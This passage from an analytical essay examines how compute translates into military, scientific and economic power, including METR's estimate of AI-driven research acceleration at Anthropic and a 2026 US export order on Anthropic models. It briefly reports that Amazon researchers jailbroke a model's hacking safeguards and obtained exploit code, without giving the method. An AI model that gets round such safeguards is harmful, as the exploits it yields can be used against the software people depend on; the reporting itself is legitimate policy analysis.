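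Language models may increase the bias because they write so well. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people defer too readily to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, in which the way options are presented changes what people choose. In an article for the Australian Army, Guthrie worries that planners will stop thinking through problems and only approve the software's answers, which would leave the force with "validators rather than thinkers". Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, note that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning exercises for several years, but that its effect on how people think and decide remains unexplored.

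### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) explains why faster machines might make people more important in war. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as what an object in a photograph is. Just as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink, easier prediction makes data and judgement more valuable. Predictions are based on data, and turning them into decisions takes judgement about what matters and how much.

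In a decision to strike, a better model can supply a more accurate probability that the target is genuine, but someone still has to decide how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance that a building is an enemy command post, or odds of nine to one. Striking makes sense if a mistake would be less than nine times as bad as a success would be good. A commander who considers a mistake five times as bad will strike, while one who considers it 20 times as bad will wait until the probability exceeds 95 per cent.

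From this, Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation should do best where the data are good and the goals are clear, as in routine logistics. Where the data are good but the goals conflict, people and machines should work together. Where the data are bad and the goals conflict, people have to decide. The most dangerous combination is a clear goal with bad data, because the organisation is confident enough to automate and the machine is wrong. Minab resembles this case, whether or not AI chose the target. Everyone agreed that a naval base was worth striking, but the record of the base's boundary was years out of date.

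They also expect rivals to adapt. A rival can corrupt the data or create situations in which the right goal is hard to determine, for example by placing weapons among civilians. If so, a state gains less from having the most compute than from reliable data and officers with good judgement, neither of which it can get by restricting chip exports.

Goldfarb and Lindsay assume that judgement is a human task. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategy in Canberra, questions that assumption in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Smith agrees that judgement becomes more important when analysis is plentiful and easy to produce. But he defines strategy as calculating how means relate to political ends under uncertainty, and that definition does not require a human to do the calculating. He therefore leaves open whether AI can only support judgement or might one day exercise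 it, and defers the consequences for authority and responsibility to a second essay.

It is hard to test whether a model can weigh aims as wisely as a good general. Researchers can score a forecast because the event either happens or doesn't, but people disagree about whether a past war was worth fighting even when they know everything that followed. A model might therefore have good judgment without anyone being able to prove it. Even with proof, a government would have to decide whether to give the model authority over such decisions, and citizens would want to know whom to hold responsible for the result.

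### Planning depth

AI can also help a side increase its planning depth, which is the number of moves, its own and its rival's, that it can evaluate before it acts. A chess player who answers instantly but sees only one move ahead will usually lose to a slower player who sees five.

Each further move a staff plans ahead multiplies the number of sequences it must evaluate. With ten plausible options at each move, looking two moves ahead means evaluating 100 sequences, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. In general, a staff that can evaluate *N* sequences, with *b* options at each move, can look log *N* / log *b* moves ahead. Ten times as much compute therefore adds only one move in this example. With a hundred times as much, a commander can get the same plan a hundred times sooner or, in the same time, a plan that looks two moves further ahead.

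Knowing which options to ignore helps more. If the staff can safely dismiss seven of the ten options at each move, the same million evaluations reach more than twelve moves ahead instead of six. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind reported that in chess their AlphaZero program examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the leading chess program. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games between them and lost six, because it was better at telling which positions were worth examining.

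Deep planning works much less well in war than in chess, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. If a model predicts each of a rival's moves correctly 80 per cent of the time, it has about a 26 per cent chance of getting six in a row right. Beyond a few moves, extra compute mostly goes to exploring futures that will not happen. Understanding the rival better, which is part of what Boyd called orientation, would make it useful to plan further ahead.

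A state with a lot of compute could gain more from planning further ahead than from deciding faster. Once a decision takes minutes, review and a missile's flight take up most of the time, so faster analysis saves almost no time. Planning further ahead can keep improving the plan, though slowly. This argument is untested, because nobody has published a measurement of how far ahead any real military staff can plan, with or without AI.

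### What tempo achieved in Iran

The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools let American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". By Boyd's theory, a government that lost so many leaders so quickly should have been close to collapse.

Iran's government survived, and Khamenei's son now leads it. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Iran's nuclear programme was unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks and political support. The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that on 7 December talks were stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes.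 The United States was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Faster targeting makes a list run out sooner. A list of 13,000 strikes lasts 38 days at the campaign's average rate and less than three days at the 5,000 a day that Manson's book describes. But the other government does not have to give in when the list runs out. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

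The war is only one case, and nobody can observe how a slower campaign would have gone. It might have given Iran time to hide more launchers and protect its leaders. Air power may also have been unable to achieve American aims at any speed. But the United States had a much faster decision cycle than Iran for nine months and did not get the settlement it wanted. Iran did not need to decide faster than its enemy to keep up the pressure, because it could threaten slow, visible oil tankers in a narrow strait.

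## Scaling innovation: how computing power becomes discoveries and economic strength

Better weapons and a richer economy come from innovation, which takes years, rather than from choosing targets faster. Pruet and colleagues ask whether ten times the compute brings decisively faster discovery, a question close to the real case of the United States and China. Economic theory suggests that the country with more compute would innovate faster, but by much less than ten times unless AI takes over much of the research.

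### How research adds to knowledge

Economists often describe innovation with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = *k* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

*A* is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from productivity because they can't count ideas directly. *R* is research effort, meaning researchers and their equipment. The constant *k* sets the overall scale.

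The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is usually below 1 because people working on the same problem duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort produces about 3.2 times as many new ideas a year.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old discoveries help people make new ones, as the microscope helped biologists find bacteria, and negative if people make the easy discoveries first and only hard ones remain. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) allows for both possibilities and adds an indirect effect, in which knowledge makes a country richer and so able to spend more on research.

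If φ is below 1, a country needs more and more research to keep its knowledge growing at the same percentage rate. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that by the 2010s the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years.

Now take two countries that exchange no ideas. Research effort grows equally fast in both, but one always has ten times as much. Dividing the formula by *A* gives the percentage growth of knowledge in each country, *kR*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>1−φ</sup>. The leader's knowledge grows faster at first. As its *A* rises, its growth slows, until both countries grow at the same rate. At that point *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>1−φ</sup> is equal in the two countries, so

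*A*<sub>1</sub> / *A*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> / *R*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>λ/(1−φ)</sup> = 10<sup>λ/(1−φ)</sup>

If λ and φ are both 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the leader ends up with ten times as much knowledge. If φ is −1 instead, the exponent is 0.25 and the leader has only 1.8 times as much.

The leader also takes a long time to get there. The table shows what happens if two countries start out equal and one suddenly raises its research effort tenfold, with λ at 0.5 and effort in both growing by 4 per cent a year.

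| Years since the increase | Knowledge ratio if φ = 0.5 | Knowledge ratio if φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Long run | 10 | 1.8 |

A government planning for the next decade should therefore expect something like the first row. That could still matter a great deal in a narrow field such as missile defence, where being slightly better may decide whether a weapon works.

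Nobody knows the exponents well. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates, including Porter and Stern's for the OECD's mostly rich member countries. When Porter and Stern allowed for ideas crossing borders, their estimates of φ ranged from 0.02 to 0.90. If λ is 0.5, the lowest estimate implies a long-run ratio of 3.2 and the highest implies 100,000. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what a lead depends on than for predicting its size.

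Ten times the compute also yields less than ten times the research effort, because compute lets researchers run more experiments but they still have to think of them and interpret the results. If compute and researchers matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product, a country with ten times the compute and the same number of researchers has only 3.2 times the effort. With λ at 0.5, it would produce about 1.8 times as many new ideas a year.

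### Shared ideas and automated research

Countries exchange ideas through journals, trade, migration and theft, which limits how far ahead a leader can get. Suppose a leader's knowledge grows by 4 per cent a year and a follower can use every new idea five years later. The leader can then be at most 22 per cent ahead, however much it spends on research. Sometimes the delay is very short. In 2021, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with a large database of predictions, so Chinese biologists could use them as soon as American ones could.

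When the leader progresses faster, the same delay leaves the follower further behind. If AI raised the leader's growth to 40 per cent a year, a five-year delay would put the leader 5.4 times ahead, even if the follower copied as quickly as before.

AI that does research could bring such growth about. Let *A* now mean knowledge of how to build AI, and let AI systems do all the research on it. Better methods get more work out of each chip, so research effort is compute multiplied by knowledge, *C* × *A*. Putting this into the formula gives

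new ideas per year = *k* × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ+φ</sup>

A tenfold lead in compute now counts in full, because the chips replace the researchers as well as running their experiments. Each discovery also makes the next one easier. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −1, the long-run knowledge ratio rises only slightly, from 1.8 to about 2.2. But if λ and φ are both 0.5, the leader's knowledge grows 3.2 times as fast as the follower's in percentage terms for as long as both sides keep their compute constant, so the ratio has no upper limit.

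The threshold is λ + φ = 1, or equivalently λ/(1−φ) = 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) calls this ratio the returns to research effort. If it exceeds 1, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added another chip. When AI systems build their own successors, this acceleration is called recursive self-improvement.

The compute needed for experiments may prevent AI systems from rapidly accelerating AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI developers can replace compute with research labor. In its main model, the two are good substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress without much extra compute. A second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, the two hardly substitute for each other, so extra AI researchers would add little without more chips.

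Such a bottleneck would slow everyone, but it would make a compute lead more important. A country with few chips and good AI models might catch up if clever ideas could replace experiments, but if they can't, the country with more chips can test more of its ideas. Which model is closer to the truth matters a great deal, and there is little data behind either. The open problems listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) include estimating when acceleration sustains itself in a whole economy and modeling researchers' taste, their sense of which problems are worth working on.

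### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from one American company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

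METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

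When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A doubling does not by itself show that AI caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Another possible cause is a new technique. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People could have invented that technique without AI.

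If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labour. Finding ideas faster also uses them up faster, so Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold increase, with wide uncertainty.

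Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. The estimate is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff have reported informally. It also gives a rough real-world answer to the question about tenfold effort. Ten times the labour, with compute growing as before, seems to have doubled the pace of progress.

Other figures measure how much of the work AI now does. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, stresses that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone should have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

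In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of research that AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

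These ratings are weaker evidence than METR's because the company's own model supplied them, and they don't show how much time anyone saved. An earlier test comes closer to measuring research skill. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

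### What other governments cannot read

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. They also include its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

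These are the parts a rival government would most want to read. Suppose an analyst in Beijing has to judge whether the American lead will grow. The public figures show one company sped up, but a one-off improvement in method and a self-reinforcing process would look much the same over one year. The analyst needs to know what caused the speed-up and what could stop it. Without that information, one government may assume the worst and another may dismiss the claim as marketing.

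The American government can obtain evidence from Anthropic that foreign governments can't. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz endorses the proposal. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. But access does let outsiders check a company's judgement. Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

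METR's result concerns one company, but the national advantage of the United States also depends on how much its rivals speed up. Chinese developers use AI for research too, and their models trail American ones by months. If AI doubled the pace of progress in the United States and multiplied it by 1.6 in China, the American lead would grow each year by about five months of progress at the old pace. If only American laboratories sped up, it would grow by a full year of such progress.

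### Problems a computer can check

Mathematics turns compute into discoveries more directly than any other field because it needs no laboratory and software can check a proof line by line. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for the proof checker Lean, a release that computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction, so the AI did more than recombine what mathematicians had already tried. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November, also produced with AI.

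These results show that AI can now produce ideas that the best people in a field had missed for decades. They give the United States little advantage, because OpenAI published its proof and a mathematician in Shanghai can build on it as easily as one in Boston. A state gains more from results that its companies don't publish, such as the weaknesses recently found in cryptography.

Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of deep learning that enough computing power and data will eventually solve any problem where people can measure success. Success in much of science is harder to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can verify and on open-ended ones. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly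 rejected the results. This is compatible with METR's finding, which covers well-specified tasks, but it makes it risky to assume that a doubling on such tasks means a doubling in research generally. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that experts are also divided: some expect full automation of AI research, while others see an extension of ordinary software tools.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. Their main argument is that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because patients need time to respond and regulators want proof of safety. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight of trials, making discovery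 ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4.

Compute could also help by making trials more likely to succeed, which that arithmetic leaves out. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better models raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, although each trial would take as long as before. Countries can also change the bottleneck, and Kapoor and colleagues want them to. They ask what hinders testing drugs partly by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently. A state with less compute but faster trials might therefore get more new medicines than one with more compute.

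### Ding's argument about the rise of great powers

Discoveries add to national power only when people use them. This is the central argument of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over time and have uses throughout the economy. A country can spread these technologies without having invented them. Many scholars had argued instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or cars, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

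Ding studies three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain overtook its rivals, and Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades than to the cotton industry, the usual explanation. Britain had more mechanics than France who could build, adapt and repair machines, although France had excellent scientists.

By the First World War, the United States had overtaken Britain. Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced new industry of the period, but American firms had an advantage in machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

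The third case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained many more software engineers.

On this account, a broad supply of average engineers matters more than a few brilliant laboratories. Ding had earlier applied this idea to China. On indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China ranked about 14th on average for its capacity to innovate and about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. Anyone who looked only at its best laboratories and companies would have overestimated its prospects.

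Electricity shows why technologies take so long to spread. Pruet and colleagues note that factory owners at first just replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor. Most of the gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view, also compares AI to electricity and the internet.

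Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other causes. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. Japan's growth collapsed after a property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, and its workforce soon began to shrink. Hindsight also makes it easier to pick out the technology that mattered. And inventing a technology can help to spread it, since the engineers who build the first machines teach others how to use them.

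Ding's theory concerns long-run economic power, but the outcome of a war can depend on a single industry. When Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German chemists made explosives from nitrogen in the air, using a process their industry had just developed. Without that lead in chemicals, Germany would probably have run short of munitions early in the war.

The theory may also fit AI less well than earlier technologies such as the electric motor, because AI could help design better AI. If AI increasingly does AI research, the country at the frontier could pull far ahead in a few years, before diffusion has had much effect. METR's evidence makes this possibility more serious than when Ding wrote the book. But a country with better models still needs firms that will use them, so a rapid lead would at most delay the point at which the theory applies.

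### Who uses AI more

By Ding's standard, how much American and Chinese firms use AI is a better indicator of future power than the American lead in compute. The two countries count that use so differently that no one can compare their figures exactly.

In mid-2025 about 9 per cent of businesses in a large, regular US Census Bureau survey said they used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the bureau asked instead about use in any part of the business, and the share rose to about 17 or 18 per cent. Much of the increase came from the new wording. Most American firms are very small, so the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI is much higher.

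China has no comparable public survey, but its industry ministry said in January 2026 that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used AI. That figure does not show that Chinese firms are ahead, because large firms everywhere adopt new technology earlier than small ones, and the ministry has an interest in reporting success.

Counts of individual users conflict even more. Microsoft estimated that 28 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16 per cent of working-age Chinese. China's official internet centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population and about three times the number Microsoft's estimate implies. Microsoft relies largely on data from its own products, which are less common in China, while the Chinese centre uses surveys and may count people who have tried a chatbot once.

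Microsoft's data do support Ding in one respect, by showing that inventing AI and using it widely are different achievements. The United States makes most of the leading models but ranked only 24th in the world in its share of users, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

China is strongest in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than half of the world's total, and about 34,000 in the United States. By the federation's count, China also had more robots per factory worker than the United States in 2023, even though it has far more factory workers. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and don't use AI, but they still give China an advantage in adopting it, because a factory that already runs on software and sensors can add AI more easily than one that relies on manual work.

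More compute helps a country use AI widely as well as invent it. If millions of firms run AI agents all day, they will need many chips, and a country without enough will have to ration them or buy the service abroad. Today, though, many American firms use far less AI than they could, for reasons other than a shortage of chips. A small manufacturer in Ohio, for example, may lack usable data or anyone who knows how to reorganise the work.

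### The Genesis Mission and AI Plus

The two governments are trying to speed up different parts of this process. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order also calls for a review of robotic laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI, which addresses the bottleneck that worries many economists.

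The target is ambitious. By the formula for new ideas, if λ is 0.5, doubling the annual number of new ideas takes four times the research effort, and more if ideas get harder to find. AI that did much of the research could supply that effort, but only in fields where experiments could keep pace with it.

AI Plus mainly promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for applying AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and new kinds of smart device by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A manufacturing plan followed in January 2026, with goals such as 1,000 high-quality industrial agents by 2027.

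AI Plus is closer to what Ding recommends, but its targets measure installations rather than what firms gain from them. Ding's mechanics and engineers spread machinery because their customers made money from it. The guidelines do not make clear what qualifies as uptake, and local officials whose careers depend on reaching 70 per cent have good reason to include doubtful cases. A factory can report that it has installed an agent even if its work has not changed.

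Each programme could also help its own country's rivals. If Genesis leads to a better battery material and its researchers publish the recipe, Chinese factories could use it too. China already makes most of the world's batteries, so its firms might well bring the material to market first.

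## Withholding access: how a state can cut others off from chips, models and data

A state that can't stop its discoveries from spreading can still withhold the chips and models that help to produce them. Political scientists call the general method weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the idea in *Weaponized interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that states with authority over those hubs can use them against others. They were challenging the view that globalisation spreads power among many players.

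Hubs form because they reduce the number of links a network needs. Suppose banks in 100 countries want to exchange payment messages. Connecting every pair of countries takes 4,950 links, while connecting each country to one hub takes only 100. But whoever controls the hub can read all the messages, and can exclude a country without persuading the other 99 to cut it off.

Farrell and Newman call the power to watch others the "panopticon effect", after a prison design that lets one guard see every inmate. They call the power to shut others out the "chokepoint effect". The United States has used both powers through SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

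Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a hub on its territory also needs the legal authority and domestic institutions to exploit it. In their second case, the internet, Washington could collect data from American companies but had no comparable means of shutting foreigners out. In June 2026, it found such a means for AI models in export law.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the aim as a bargaining advantage. A cut-off with this aim works if the other side gives in, after which access can resume. A state may also cut off a rival simply to keep it weak, which works only for as long as the rival has no substitute.

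### What each layer reveals

The two powers vary a great deal between the layers of an AI ecosystem.

| Layer | What its controller can observe | How it can deny access | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyers and shipments, but little about later use | Refuse an export licence | Chips already delivered |
| Cloud services | Who rents how much computing | Close the account | Data copied elsewhere |
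| Models run by their maker | Questions and answers | Block the user | Past answers |
| Open-weight models | Nothing after the download | Withhold the next version | The model |
| Satellite images | Which places a customer asks to see | Suspend or delay deliveries | Old images |

Models that run in their makers' data centres reveal the most about their users. Anthropic stores data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse, so if a foreign ministry uses Fable, an American company holds a month of its questions. American courts can order companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. No public evidence shows that the US government has read a foreign government's questions this way.

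Withholding access can reduce what a state learns about those it cuts off. A Chinese laboratory that rents American cloud computers reveals roughly how much computing it needs. If Washington closes the account and the laboratory moves to Huawei's chips, American officials lose that information.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. On 2 June the company announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join.

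A week later Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreigner inside it, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone,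 including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with officials that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes a wider concern that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could misuse such models.

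Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model under that standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

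Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners something that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had also tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release.

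### Who lost access, and who got it back first

Despite the shutdown, some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including two American companies, Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

Accounts differ over what ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost. Constantin's article says the order cut ENISA off. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June only that access was coming, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes an offer whose terms were still under discussion. ENISA may therefore have lost access it had been promised but did not yet have. It had the model by 10 September, when the European Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The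 New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A newer version existed by then, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says ENISA did not receive it. The American order accounts for only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating the terms.

Britain asked Washington for an exemption and reportedly had "zero chance" of getting one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026) and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* both quote that phrase, but they took it from the same unnamed source in The Telegraph, so they do not confirm each other. City AM also reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, as later happened with Fable.

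At the G7 summit in France that week, several governments talked with Lutnick about access for "trusted partners", according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The EU also held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate not only with the company that made the model but also with the government that could switch it off.

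On 26 June the government let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but the government ended the dispute with more insight into unreleased models than before. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the government can also restrict access again whenever it chooses.

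*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool rather than a deliberate use of power over foreigners. The facts mostly support this, since the order also cut off Americans and ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, told the Financial Times that export controls were a poor tool for the purpose because they stopped allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. Whatever its purpose, the order showed that Washington can cut foreign users off from a frontier model within hours, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

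### How much the order withheld

The effect of losing a model depends on how much better it is than the next one available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, was about three months ahead. A user who switched from Mythos to GPT-5.5 would therefore have lost roughly four months of progress.

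Epoch AI could not tell how much better the preview was at finding flaws, the ability that matters most to defenders. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262 per cent above their 2025 level. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried the preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

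Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Eighteen days without such a model may not matter much to most users. An indefinite ban would have harmed foreign defenders more, especially if attackers had obtained a similar model elsewhere.

### Ukraine without American intelligence

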